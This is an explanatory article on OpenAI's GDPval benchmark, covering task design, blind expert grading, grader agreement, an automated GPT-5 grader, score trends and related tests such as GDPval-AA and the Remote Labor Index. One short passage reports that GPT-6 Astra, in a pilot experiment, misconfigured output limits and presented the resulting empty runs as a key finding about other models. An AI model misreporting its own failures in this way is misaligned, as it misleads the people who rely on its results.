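# GDPval: OpenAI's comparison of AI work products with those of industry experts

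## How the tasks were made and graded

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests how well AI models do professional work on a computer. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because its tasks come from the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Each of the 1,320 tasks asks for a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, legal memo, slide deck or care plan. A professional from the relevant occupation then compares a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of these comparisons.

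Economists usually track a technology through adoption rates, usage patterns and growth figures, which the paper describing the test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), calls lagging indicators. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because rules, procedures and habits had to change first. OpenAI wanted a direct test of what models can do, which should give evidence before any of that happens. The company's post announcing the test, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives a second reason, that exam questions and coding contests, the staples of earlier AI testing, fall short of what many people do in their everyday work.

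### Choosing the occupations

To choose occupations, the researchers first took every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. There were nine: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members. Within each sector, they ranked occupations by total wages (roughly, headcount times average pay) and kept the top five that were mainly digital. Retail had only four, so the total was 44 occupations.

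The researchers identified digital occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used each task's description to classify it as either digital or knowledge work, or manual work. The researchers weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as digital if tasks in the first category made up at least 60% of the total weight.

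Counter and rental clerks narrowly passed with 64%, based on ten digital tasks out of sixteen. GPT-4o classed advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had classed the advice as manual too, the clerks would have dropped to 57% and been excluded. Patwardhan and colleagues checked the measure as a whole against an established scheme from labor economics and found that occupations with a higher digital share involve more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work. This is good support for the general ordering of occupations, but it helps less with cases near the threshold.

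People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, including pay for work done away from a screen. Registered nurses account for $323 billion of that. The full set has 30 tasks for every occupation, though general and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion. The published wages for the ten occupations in real estate and information add up to about 3% of the total, but these occupations supply 23% of the tasks. A GDPval score therefore weights occupations equally, and weighting them by wages could give a different result.

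### Writing and reviewing the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct outreach, and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Pay started at $40 an hour and did not depend on how the models performed. Most of the experts lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and every task is in English.

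The experts based the tasks on work they had done in their careers. Each writer first had to have a practice task approved by a reviewer. OpenAI's models then screened every submission for obvious problems, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, though writers could ignore the models' feedback. Human review had three stages. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules, someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided, and a third reviewer worked with the writer to revise it until it met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

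Patwardhan and colleagues give the average task length as seven hours of expert work in one place and 9.5 hours in another, for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. The median, five hours, is probably the better guide, since a few very long tasks pull the average up. The task writers estimated all of these times, and reviewers then checked the estimates.

Careful review can establish that a task is realistic, but Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* pointed out soon after the launch that it is harder to establish whether a set of tasks represents an occupation. A recreation worker who directs a summer camp may think first of activities and equipment rentals, while one at a city community center may spend the week scheduling rooms and doing paperwork. Each occupation had at least five contributors, which reduces this problem a little.

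### One task, from request to deliverable

The *GDPval* conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues reproduces the full request for one of the concierge tasks. The concierge team at a private golf club in Hawaii manages reservations for incoming members, who can stay on the property while they buy or build a house. The request is for a PDF standard operating procedure that takes a colleague through every step of entering a reservation, with screenshots. It should be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen.

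The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps for reserving through the club's booking system and the other containing the screenshots. Since the steps are supplied, the model only has to put them in order, match each to the right screenshot, leave nothing out and lay the result out well. A concierge acting as grader then compares two PDFs, one from the expert who wrote the task and one from a model, and judges which better fulfils the request. The grader also sees the request and both Word files.

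Other tasks require the model to find more of the information itself. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote in Excel. The prices come in a spreadsheet, but the model has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. By their count, more than half of the tasks require this kind of research. They see two problems with this. First, web pages disappear, which had already affected two of the public tasks by February 2026. Second, about 5% of the tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a later model can answer them with hindsight.

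About two thirds of tasks come with at least one reference file, in formats that include photos, video, audio and engineering drawings. The tasks rely less on a model's vision than these formats suggest. In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark for visual work, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPval without its image-viewing tool, and its score on the experts' checklists stayed at 88%. The model could read most of the important information with code because it was in spreadsheets and machine-readable text.

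### What share of the work the tasks cover

OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, as a public "gold subset", and the published expert comparisons use only these. Patwardhan and colleagues found that this subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 work activities (63%), which is the sense in which GDPval covers a majority of them. At the more detailed level of O*NET tasks, it covers only 208 of 1,470 (14%).

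The two figures are far apart because the categories differ so much in breadth. A work activity is something like "thinking creatively", which a single marketing deck is enough to cover. An O*NET task is closer to a line in a job description, such as computing charges and receiving payments. The gold subset covers about five of these tasks per occupation. It samples a broad range of work, but its results for any single occupation rest on very little evidence.

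### Blind comparison

For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so the seven models in the first round would have taken about 14,000 hours of professional time if graders made each comparison separately. Grading may have taken less time than that, because Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) wrote in the first version of the paper that graders ranked "two or more" deliverables at a time.

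The 1,980 verdicts are not fully independent. Each task has nine verdicts, all based on comparing the model's work with the same human deliverable, which the task's writer made. If that deliverable is mediocre, the model has an advantage in all nine comparisons.

The researchers removed model names from filenames but left style and content unchanged, and they concede that graders may sometimes have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which were another clue, though the researchers mention them only when discussing formatting. A grader who recognized a model's work might have rated it lower out of suspicion or higher out of surprise, so it is hard to say whether these clues raised or lowered the models' scores.

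Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has disclosed little about the graders' instructions, including whether anything in them prompted graders to think like a paying customer and look past surface polish. Graders wrote a justification for each choice, but Transformer observed that two honest graders may still weigh accuracy, appearance and usability differently.

The models did not work under the same conditions. OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, partly to use Claude's new feature for creating files and partly because the programming interfaces handled files badly. It gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and many preinstalled software libraries. Each model probably got something near its best available set-up, which is a sensible aim, but this makes the comparison one between products. A gap of a few points between two of them may come from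 the file tools rather than the underlying models.

### How far graders agree

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

GDPval averages agreement over all pairs of graders for a deliverable, and then over all deliverables. Suppose three graders score the concierge PDF 1, 0.5 and 0. Agreement is 0.5 between the first and second graders, 0.5 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third, so the average for this deliverable is 0.33.

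Human graders reached 71% on this scale, which is less impressive when compared with what graders would score without opening the files. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of a public library of AI tests created with the UK AI Security Institute, quotes OpenAI's leaderboard for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting: 31.9% wins and, by subtraction, 2.7% ties and 65.4% losses. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would provide a baseline for the comparison.

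| The two verdicts | How often by chance | Credit | Contribution to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 53.0% | 1 | 53.0% |
| A tie and a win or loss | 5.3% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| A win and a loss | 41.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 55.6% |

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, when about 56% agreement would be expected by chance. That is 15 points above chance, or roughly a third of the 44 points between chance and full agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 at full agreement, measures this same fraction and would be about 0.34 here. This is a rough figure because the 71% is an average over all the models, and each model has its own chance level.

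Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because they considered it less directly applicable to ordered scores (loss, tie, win). This reason is not very convincing, since a weighted form of kappa gives half credit for near misses, exactly as their formula does. Correcting for chance also affects how to read their results. They found that agreement was highest for the weaker models and explained that weak work is easier to tell apart from an expert's. That may be true, but if a model loses 90% of its comparisons and never ties, two graders choosing at random at those rates would still agree 82% of the time.

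Singh and colleagues applied OpenAI's formula to their own benchmark and added the correction. Chance agreement there was 58%, much as in the example above, but human graders agreed 99.8% of the time. Their graders checked specific requirements, such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance, while GDPval's graders chose between two whole documents, a choice on which professionals evidently differ a good deal. When OpenAI showed other experts a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, 23% of the ratings favored the model's work.

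The averages are still useful despite this much disagreement, because many of the quirks of individual graders cancel out over 1,980 verdicts. Careless errors cancel only partly, and they pull every score toward 50%, the line at which OpenAI's charts put models on a par with experts. If graders flipped 15% of their verdicts at random, a model that should win 30% of the time would score 36%. The agreement figure does not show how much of the disagreement is carelessness and how much is honest difference in taste.

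### The automated grader

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that predicts which deliverable a human expert would prefer. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a scoring rubric that experts wrote and checked. It has no internet access, can run only Python code and handles audio poorly. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of limitations like these.

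The automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five points below the 71% that humans reached with each other. Five points sounds close. Measured from the 56% in the example, however, it is a drop from 15 points above chance to 10, so about a third of the usable signal is gone. (The exact loss depends on the automated grader's own mix of verdicts.)

The automated grader did worst on the strongest OpenAI models. Some of this would be expected with any strong model, because close contests are harder to call and chance agreement is lower. But the gap between the automated grader and the humans was smaller for other companies' models, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier research showing that language models tend to favor their own output. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 misses the same faults when it grades work as when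 it produces it, such as a broken layout in a slide deck.

In an outside run, Inspect Evals submitted deliverables from GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting to OpenAI's automated grader, which gave them an average score of 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points. The leaderboard figure for the same model and setting was 34.6%, even with ties counted as full wins. Self-preference would produce a gap in this direction, so the gap gives some idea of the effect's possible size, although the Inspect run used different tools for running code, which may account for some of the difference.

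OpenAI said from the start that its automated grader was experimental and no replacement for experts. OpenAI has since stopped accepting outside grading requests, according to *GDPval*, from the documentation of the open-source testing tool EvalScope. Researchers who want to score a new model on the public tasks now have to hire experts or build their own grader.

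## What the expert comparisons found

In the September 2025 results, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, close to the 50% parity line. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, was well below parity at 38.8%. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) called GPT-5 a "close second", although it trailed Claude Opus 4.1 by almost nine percentage points.

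Two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 34.1% and 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which reproduced OpenAI's chart. Another, o4-mini, scored about 29%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Some published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the order of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues use 39.0% for GPT-5 and 35.2% for o3 in their cost analysis, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported 40.6% for GPT-5.

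OpenAI described its results inconsistently. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that Claude matched or beat experts in "just over half" the tasks. The conference version changes this to "just under half", which fits the 47.6% figure. In its announcement, OpenAI says in one place that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and in another that it more than tripled in a year. The rise from 12.4% to 38.8% is a factor of 3.1, so "tripled" is the better description, though the two models came out more than a year apart, in spring 2024 and summer 2025.

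### Ties and the parity line

The 50% line is a lower bar than winning half the time, because ties count in the model's favor. Suppose a model wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, so it sits exactly on the line, yet the expert's work came out ahead 50 times and the model's only 30. Two equally good experts who tied 20 times in 100 would win 40 each, and each would score 60% against the other. If t is the share of ties, an even match gives

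win-or-tie rate = 50% + t/2

so the true break-even point rises as ties become more common. TechRadar described the 47.6% as the share of cases in which Claude did better than an expert, a mistake that this way of scoring invites.

The distinction between wins and ties hardly matters for GPT-5, because graders rarely declared ties, but it matters a good deal for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gives clear wins separately for GPT-5 and for two versions of the new model: Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and Pro, which is slower and more expensive. The ties and losses below were calculated by subtraction.

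| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than the experts on any reasonable reading, with five wins for every three losses. But ties account for 18 of the 32 points by which its headline score exceeds GPT-5's. Ties may have become more common because the model's work was closer to the expert's, or because the graders' instructions changed. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score, which rose from 37.1% for GPT-5 to 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. This score is close to what splitting the ties evenly between model and expert would give, and it is probably the fairest of the three, because 50% on it means an even match.

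The two versions of GPT-5.2 are also only three points apart on the headline score, which counts wins or ties, but ten points apart on clear wins.

Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate in their cost analysis as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's. But their 39.0% for GPT-5 evidently includes ties, because the breakdown above shows only 35.5% clear wins.

### How much could be chance

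The standard error of a percentage p from n independent verdicts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the margin on Claude's score would be 2.2 points either way. That is too small, because the nine verdicts on each task share one human deliverable. At the other extreme, if all nine always agreed, there would be only 220 independent results and the margin would be 6.6 points.

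The actual margin lies between these two extremes. If two verdicts on the same task correlate at about 0.34, the rough chance-corrected agreement worked out in the previous section, nine verdicts carry as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and the margin is about four points. Claude's 47.6% is compatible with a score of 50%, while GPT-5's 38.8% is below 50% even with the widest margin. Claude's lead over GPT-5 also looks too large to be due to chance. These margins account only for chance variation, not for any bias in how the writers chose their tasks.

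The margin of error is larger for smaller groups of tasks. By the same method, it is about 13 points for most sectors, which have 25 public tasks each, and about 28 points for each occupation, which has five. OpenAI published charts by sector and by occupation.

### Sectors and file types

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity with the experts in government, retail and wholesale, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. The margin is 13 points, so the exact order of the sectors does not mean much. Claude's lead is harder to attribute to chance, because TechRadar read the charts as placing it first in eight of the nine sectors.

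File type made a larger difference than most sectors could show. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports these win rates:

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting wins points even when the content is no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. The figures fit this fairly well. Claude, which OpenAI singled out for its formatting and slide layout, led GPT-5 by nine points on spreadsheets and trailed it by eight on plain text. (The plain-text gap could be chance, since less than a fifth of the deliverables were plain text.)

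Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the gap may instead arise because those tasks are harder for a model. Giving graders the same content with and without formatting would separate the two effects. Even if layout explains the gap, not all of it would be bias, because a client who pays for a slide deck is paying partly for how it looks.

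### Why models lost

The researchers used a model to sort the graders' written justifications into types of failure. The conference paper gives seven types, with the totals shown below. Each figure is a percentage of all comparisons for the model being graded, including those it won.

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
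| Not following instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting errors or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Gemini and Grok did badly mainly because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of comparisons and Grok in 6.0%, compared with less than 2% for Claude and GPT-5.

The table does not fit everything OpenAI wrote about GPT-5. The first version of the paper stated that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues' poster still describes its losses as concentrated in formatting. In the table, GPT-5 lost more comparisons because of instructions than because of formatting, and Claude had fewer failures of both kinds. The announcement describes GPT-5 as particularly accurate, but the difference in factual errors, 2.2% versus 2.7%, is nine comparisons out of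 1,980.

The listed failures also explain only a minority of the losses. GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, but its listed failures add up to only 18% of comparisons. Some justifications were too vague to classify, but in many losses the model's work probably had no glaring fault and the expert's was simply better. Factual errors may also be more common than the table shows, since graders can only record the ones they notice.

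### How bad the losses were

The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables also rated how bad they were. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

Since GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, these ratings translate into rough shares of everything it produced:

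| Second expert's rating | Share of rated losses | Share of all GPT-5 deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% | 2% |
| Bad, unfit for use | 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable but weaker | 48% | 29% |
| Better than the human's | 23% | 14% |

On these figures, nearly one in five GPT-5 deliverables was unusable and about one in fifty was dangerous. The ratings cover only the model's work, so we can't tell whether one in fifty is high compared with the rate for experts.

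The second experts saw only deliverables that had lost. If they had also seen the ones that won, they would have overturned some of those verdicts too. Adding the 14% in the last row to GPT-5's score, which would put it above 50%, would therefore be a mistake.

### Scores since the launch

OpenAI's best score rose by 26 points in a little over a year, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues described the trend as roughly linear. It then rose by 32 points in about four months, reaching 70.9% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored about 60% and Gemini 3 Pro about 54%, so several models had passed parity. The poster gives roughly 74% for the top model, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

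The next large gain came in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for that model, 12 points above GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a somewhat higher reasoning effort, so a better model may not account for all of the gain. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released between the two, had scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, has the most recent full comparison:

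| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If the grading followed the 2025 design, each of the top scores has a margin of error of about three points, and the top four are practically level. That would explain why the expensive Pro versions score slightly below the standard ones. Claude Opus 4.7 is a borderline case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly behind. The table does not separate wins from ties. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, it won outright about 64% of the time.

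The December post says expert human judges graded the work, but the April post does not say who or what did. The grader's identity matters because OpenAI's automated grader was least reliable on the company's strongest models.

Two other things make the later scores hard to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score by training an experimental version further, so part of the later progress may come from training aimed at this kind of task. Grading mistakes also limit how high a score can go. If graders flipped 15% of their verdicts at random, as in the earlier example, a model that deserved to win every comparison would score 85%. The real error rate is unknown, but GPT-5.5 may already be close to the highest score this method can give.

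OpenAI's next two major launches did not include a win rate against experts. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed only a rating from GDPval-AA, an outside test that uses the same tasks. In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that GDPval was missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. The tables on the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, include neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA, though the page gives a score on the Intelligence Index, a broader measure that includes GDPval-AA.

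### GDPval-AA: AI judges and an Elo rating

Both the index and GDPval-AA come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. According to the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works on OpenAI's public tasks with the same control software, which gives it a command line and a web browser. This removes the differences in tools that complicated OpenAI's launch comparison, but no human expert grades the work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that in the first version, two models answered the same request and Gemini 3 Pro judged the result a win, loss or tie.

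The results feed into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B, with a tie worth half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. The 254-point gap means the judges should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 81% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the leader with 1,760, should beat GPT-5.6 Sol only 52% of the time.

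Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful, because the absolute level depends on where the testers set the scale. In early June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.5 at 1,769 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890. In OpenAI's table a month later, the same two models were at 1,494 and 1,600. The ratings fell because Artificial Analysis had moved on June 15 to version 2, which, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, reset the scale so that human experts' deliverables are rated at about 1,000.

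The new reference point allows a rating to be converted into an expected score against experts, but the results do not match OpenAI's. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should score about 94% against an expert and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 45%. OpenAI's April figures are 84.9% and 67.3%, with ties counted as full wins. The AI judges' ratings therefore seem to imply much larger differences between models than OpenAI's graders found, although the tools also differed and the Gemini entry in the July table is a preview version. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticized version 2 for using AI judges and for the unclear basis of its human rating. The mismatch supports at least his criticism of the human rating.

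Artificial Analysis has since changed the method again. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in version 2.1 a panel of judges compares the models' work, each model attempts each task once, and the scale is fixed by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600.

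## What changes when tasks are longer or less clearly specified

All of these scores come from one-shot tasks, in which the model gets a complete written request with its files, works alone and submits one version. In the golf club task, the model could not ask the concierge team a question, and nobody sent its first PDF back with corrections.

OpenAI used legal work to illustrate what GDPval leaves out. A lawyer may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. After the lawyer drafts the brief, the client comments on it and the lawyer revises it. GDPval covers only the drafting of the brief.

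Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge (what people know from experience but haven't written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. These exclusions probably affect some occupations more than others. Social workers and customer service representatives, both in GDPval, spend much of their time talking to people and consulting confidential records, while editors can do more of their work with just a document.

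Graders nevertheless rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. Another 8% had too little detail and 3% too much. The graders were judging finished requests, not the work of finding out what to request, so their ratings are compatible with OpenAI's statement that real tasks are not always clearly defined.

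OpenAI called GDPval an early step and promised versions with more interaction and ambiguity. No interactive version seems to have come into use. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) wrote in *GDPx*, the November launch post for a rival test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GDPval still had no worthy successor, although AI companies kept reporting results on it and its offshoots.

### Shorter requests

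OpenAI ran one experiment in which it made the requests vaguer, cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these versions and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier set of public tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the 38.8% in the main results.

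A careful worker could have recovered some of the missing details, such as which spreadsheet contains the sales figures. Others, such as a client's preferred format, may be impossible to guess. Failing to find the spreadsheet is a weakness in the model, but getting the format wrong may only mean that the model had no one to ask.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not mention giving the short requests to human experts. If graders compared GPT-5's work with the original human deliverables, the experts had the advantage of knowing the whole task, which accounts for part of the drop. A fairer experiment would give a model and a professional the same vague request and let both ask questions.

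More recently, Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but it still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

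GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who saw an early draft might well have caught this. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than GPT-5, so the difficulty with open-ended work is not limited to the models that OpenAI first tested.

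### How much a better set-up helps

Other experiments in the *GDPval* paper kept the tasks the same and changed how the model worked. The simplest varied reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers. Increasing it from low to high raised o3's score by up to 4.3 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. The model was the same at each setting, so some of the losses at low effort came from stopping too soon. GPT-5's main results already include this gain because they used the high setting.

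The researchers also wrote a long prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work. It had to convert every page or slide to an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, compare the files with the request, fix any problems and check again. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five points, and the details show where the gain came from:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which GPT-5 looked at its work as images | 15% | 97% |
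| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| PDFs with stray black squares | More than half | None |

The black squares were a problem with the set-up. They may have been caused by a special hyphen that some computers display badly, which the prompt banned. GPT-5 could already inspect its own slides but rarely did so until the prompt required it.

The PowerPoint result also suggests a limit in the model. GPT-5 looked at its work in nearly every run, yet almost two thirds of the decks still had serious errors. It either missed the errors or could not fix them, and telling it to be more careful would probably not have helped much.

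The researchers wrote the prompt after studying GPT-5's mistakes, and they report no similar tuning for Claude, Gemini or Grok. Five more points would have taken GPT-5 to about 44%, so a modest amount of work on the set-up could have closed more than half its gap with Claude Opus 4.1. But neither the prompt nor the extra reasoning could supply information that a client had left out of the request.

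### Longer tasks and whole projects

In GDPval, models' win rates against experts were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer. Fewer than 55 of the 220 public tasks are that short, so their margin of error, calculated as before, is at least eight points. The steady decline is therefore better evidence than any single gap between groups. Longer tasks offer more chances to make a mistake, but they may also come from different occupations or need different kinds of files, which could explain some of the decline.

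The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on longer work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours, more than twice the median for GDPval's public tasks.

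Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good, judged by what a paying client would accept. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, delivered as a 3D model and realistic images in two colors of gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs were crude.

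The best scores have risen quickly:

| Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best model at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The best result on 240 projects has risen from six successes to 99 in about a year.

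GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% here. Both figures count ties as successes, so the basic scoring rule cannot explain most of the difference. The client standard may be stricter, but the work is also very different. Many of the freelance projects require skilled use of graphical software and several files that fit together. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

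The Center for AI Safety also used a stronger set-up for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. This allows for revision, which GDPval does not, though the reviewer has no information beyond the brief. The set-up raised scores, so better models account for only part of the increase.

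Unlike on GDPval, success on these projects did not fall as the human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety points out that models still fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet finish some coding that would take a person hours. The type of work may matter more than its length when projects are this varied. GPT-5.5 also succeeded on only 15 projects, too few to show much of a trend.

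The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated the new models' scores. GDPval-AA also relies on AI judges, so its rankings may be more reliable than the score differences it reports between models.

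Even these projects come with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Preferences and fixed standards

GDPval scores a model's work against an expert's, while some other tests score it against a list of requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the expert's file meets seven while the model's meets eight. A grader who cares only about the requirements will prefer the model's file, which counts as a full win on GDPval. On a test that gives partial credit, the model would score 80%, and on one that requires all ten, both the model and the expert would score zero. A model's file can also meet every requirement and still lose on GDPval because the expert's is better.

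Pass-or-fail scores can also rise suddenly, suggesting a breakthrough, when a model improves only slightly on each requirement. If a model meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, independently, it meets all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all ten about 60% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's scores show how much depends on the tasks and the scoring rule:

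| Test | What counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own work | Requirements met | 65% |
| Epoch's own work | Tasks acceptable without changes | 0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 20.8% |
| GDPx | Task scores, with law and finance pass-or-fail | 9.6% |

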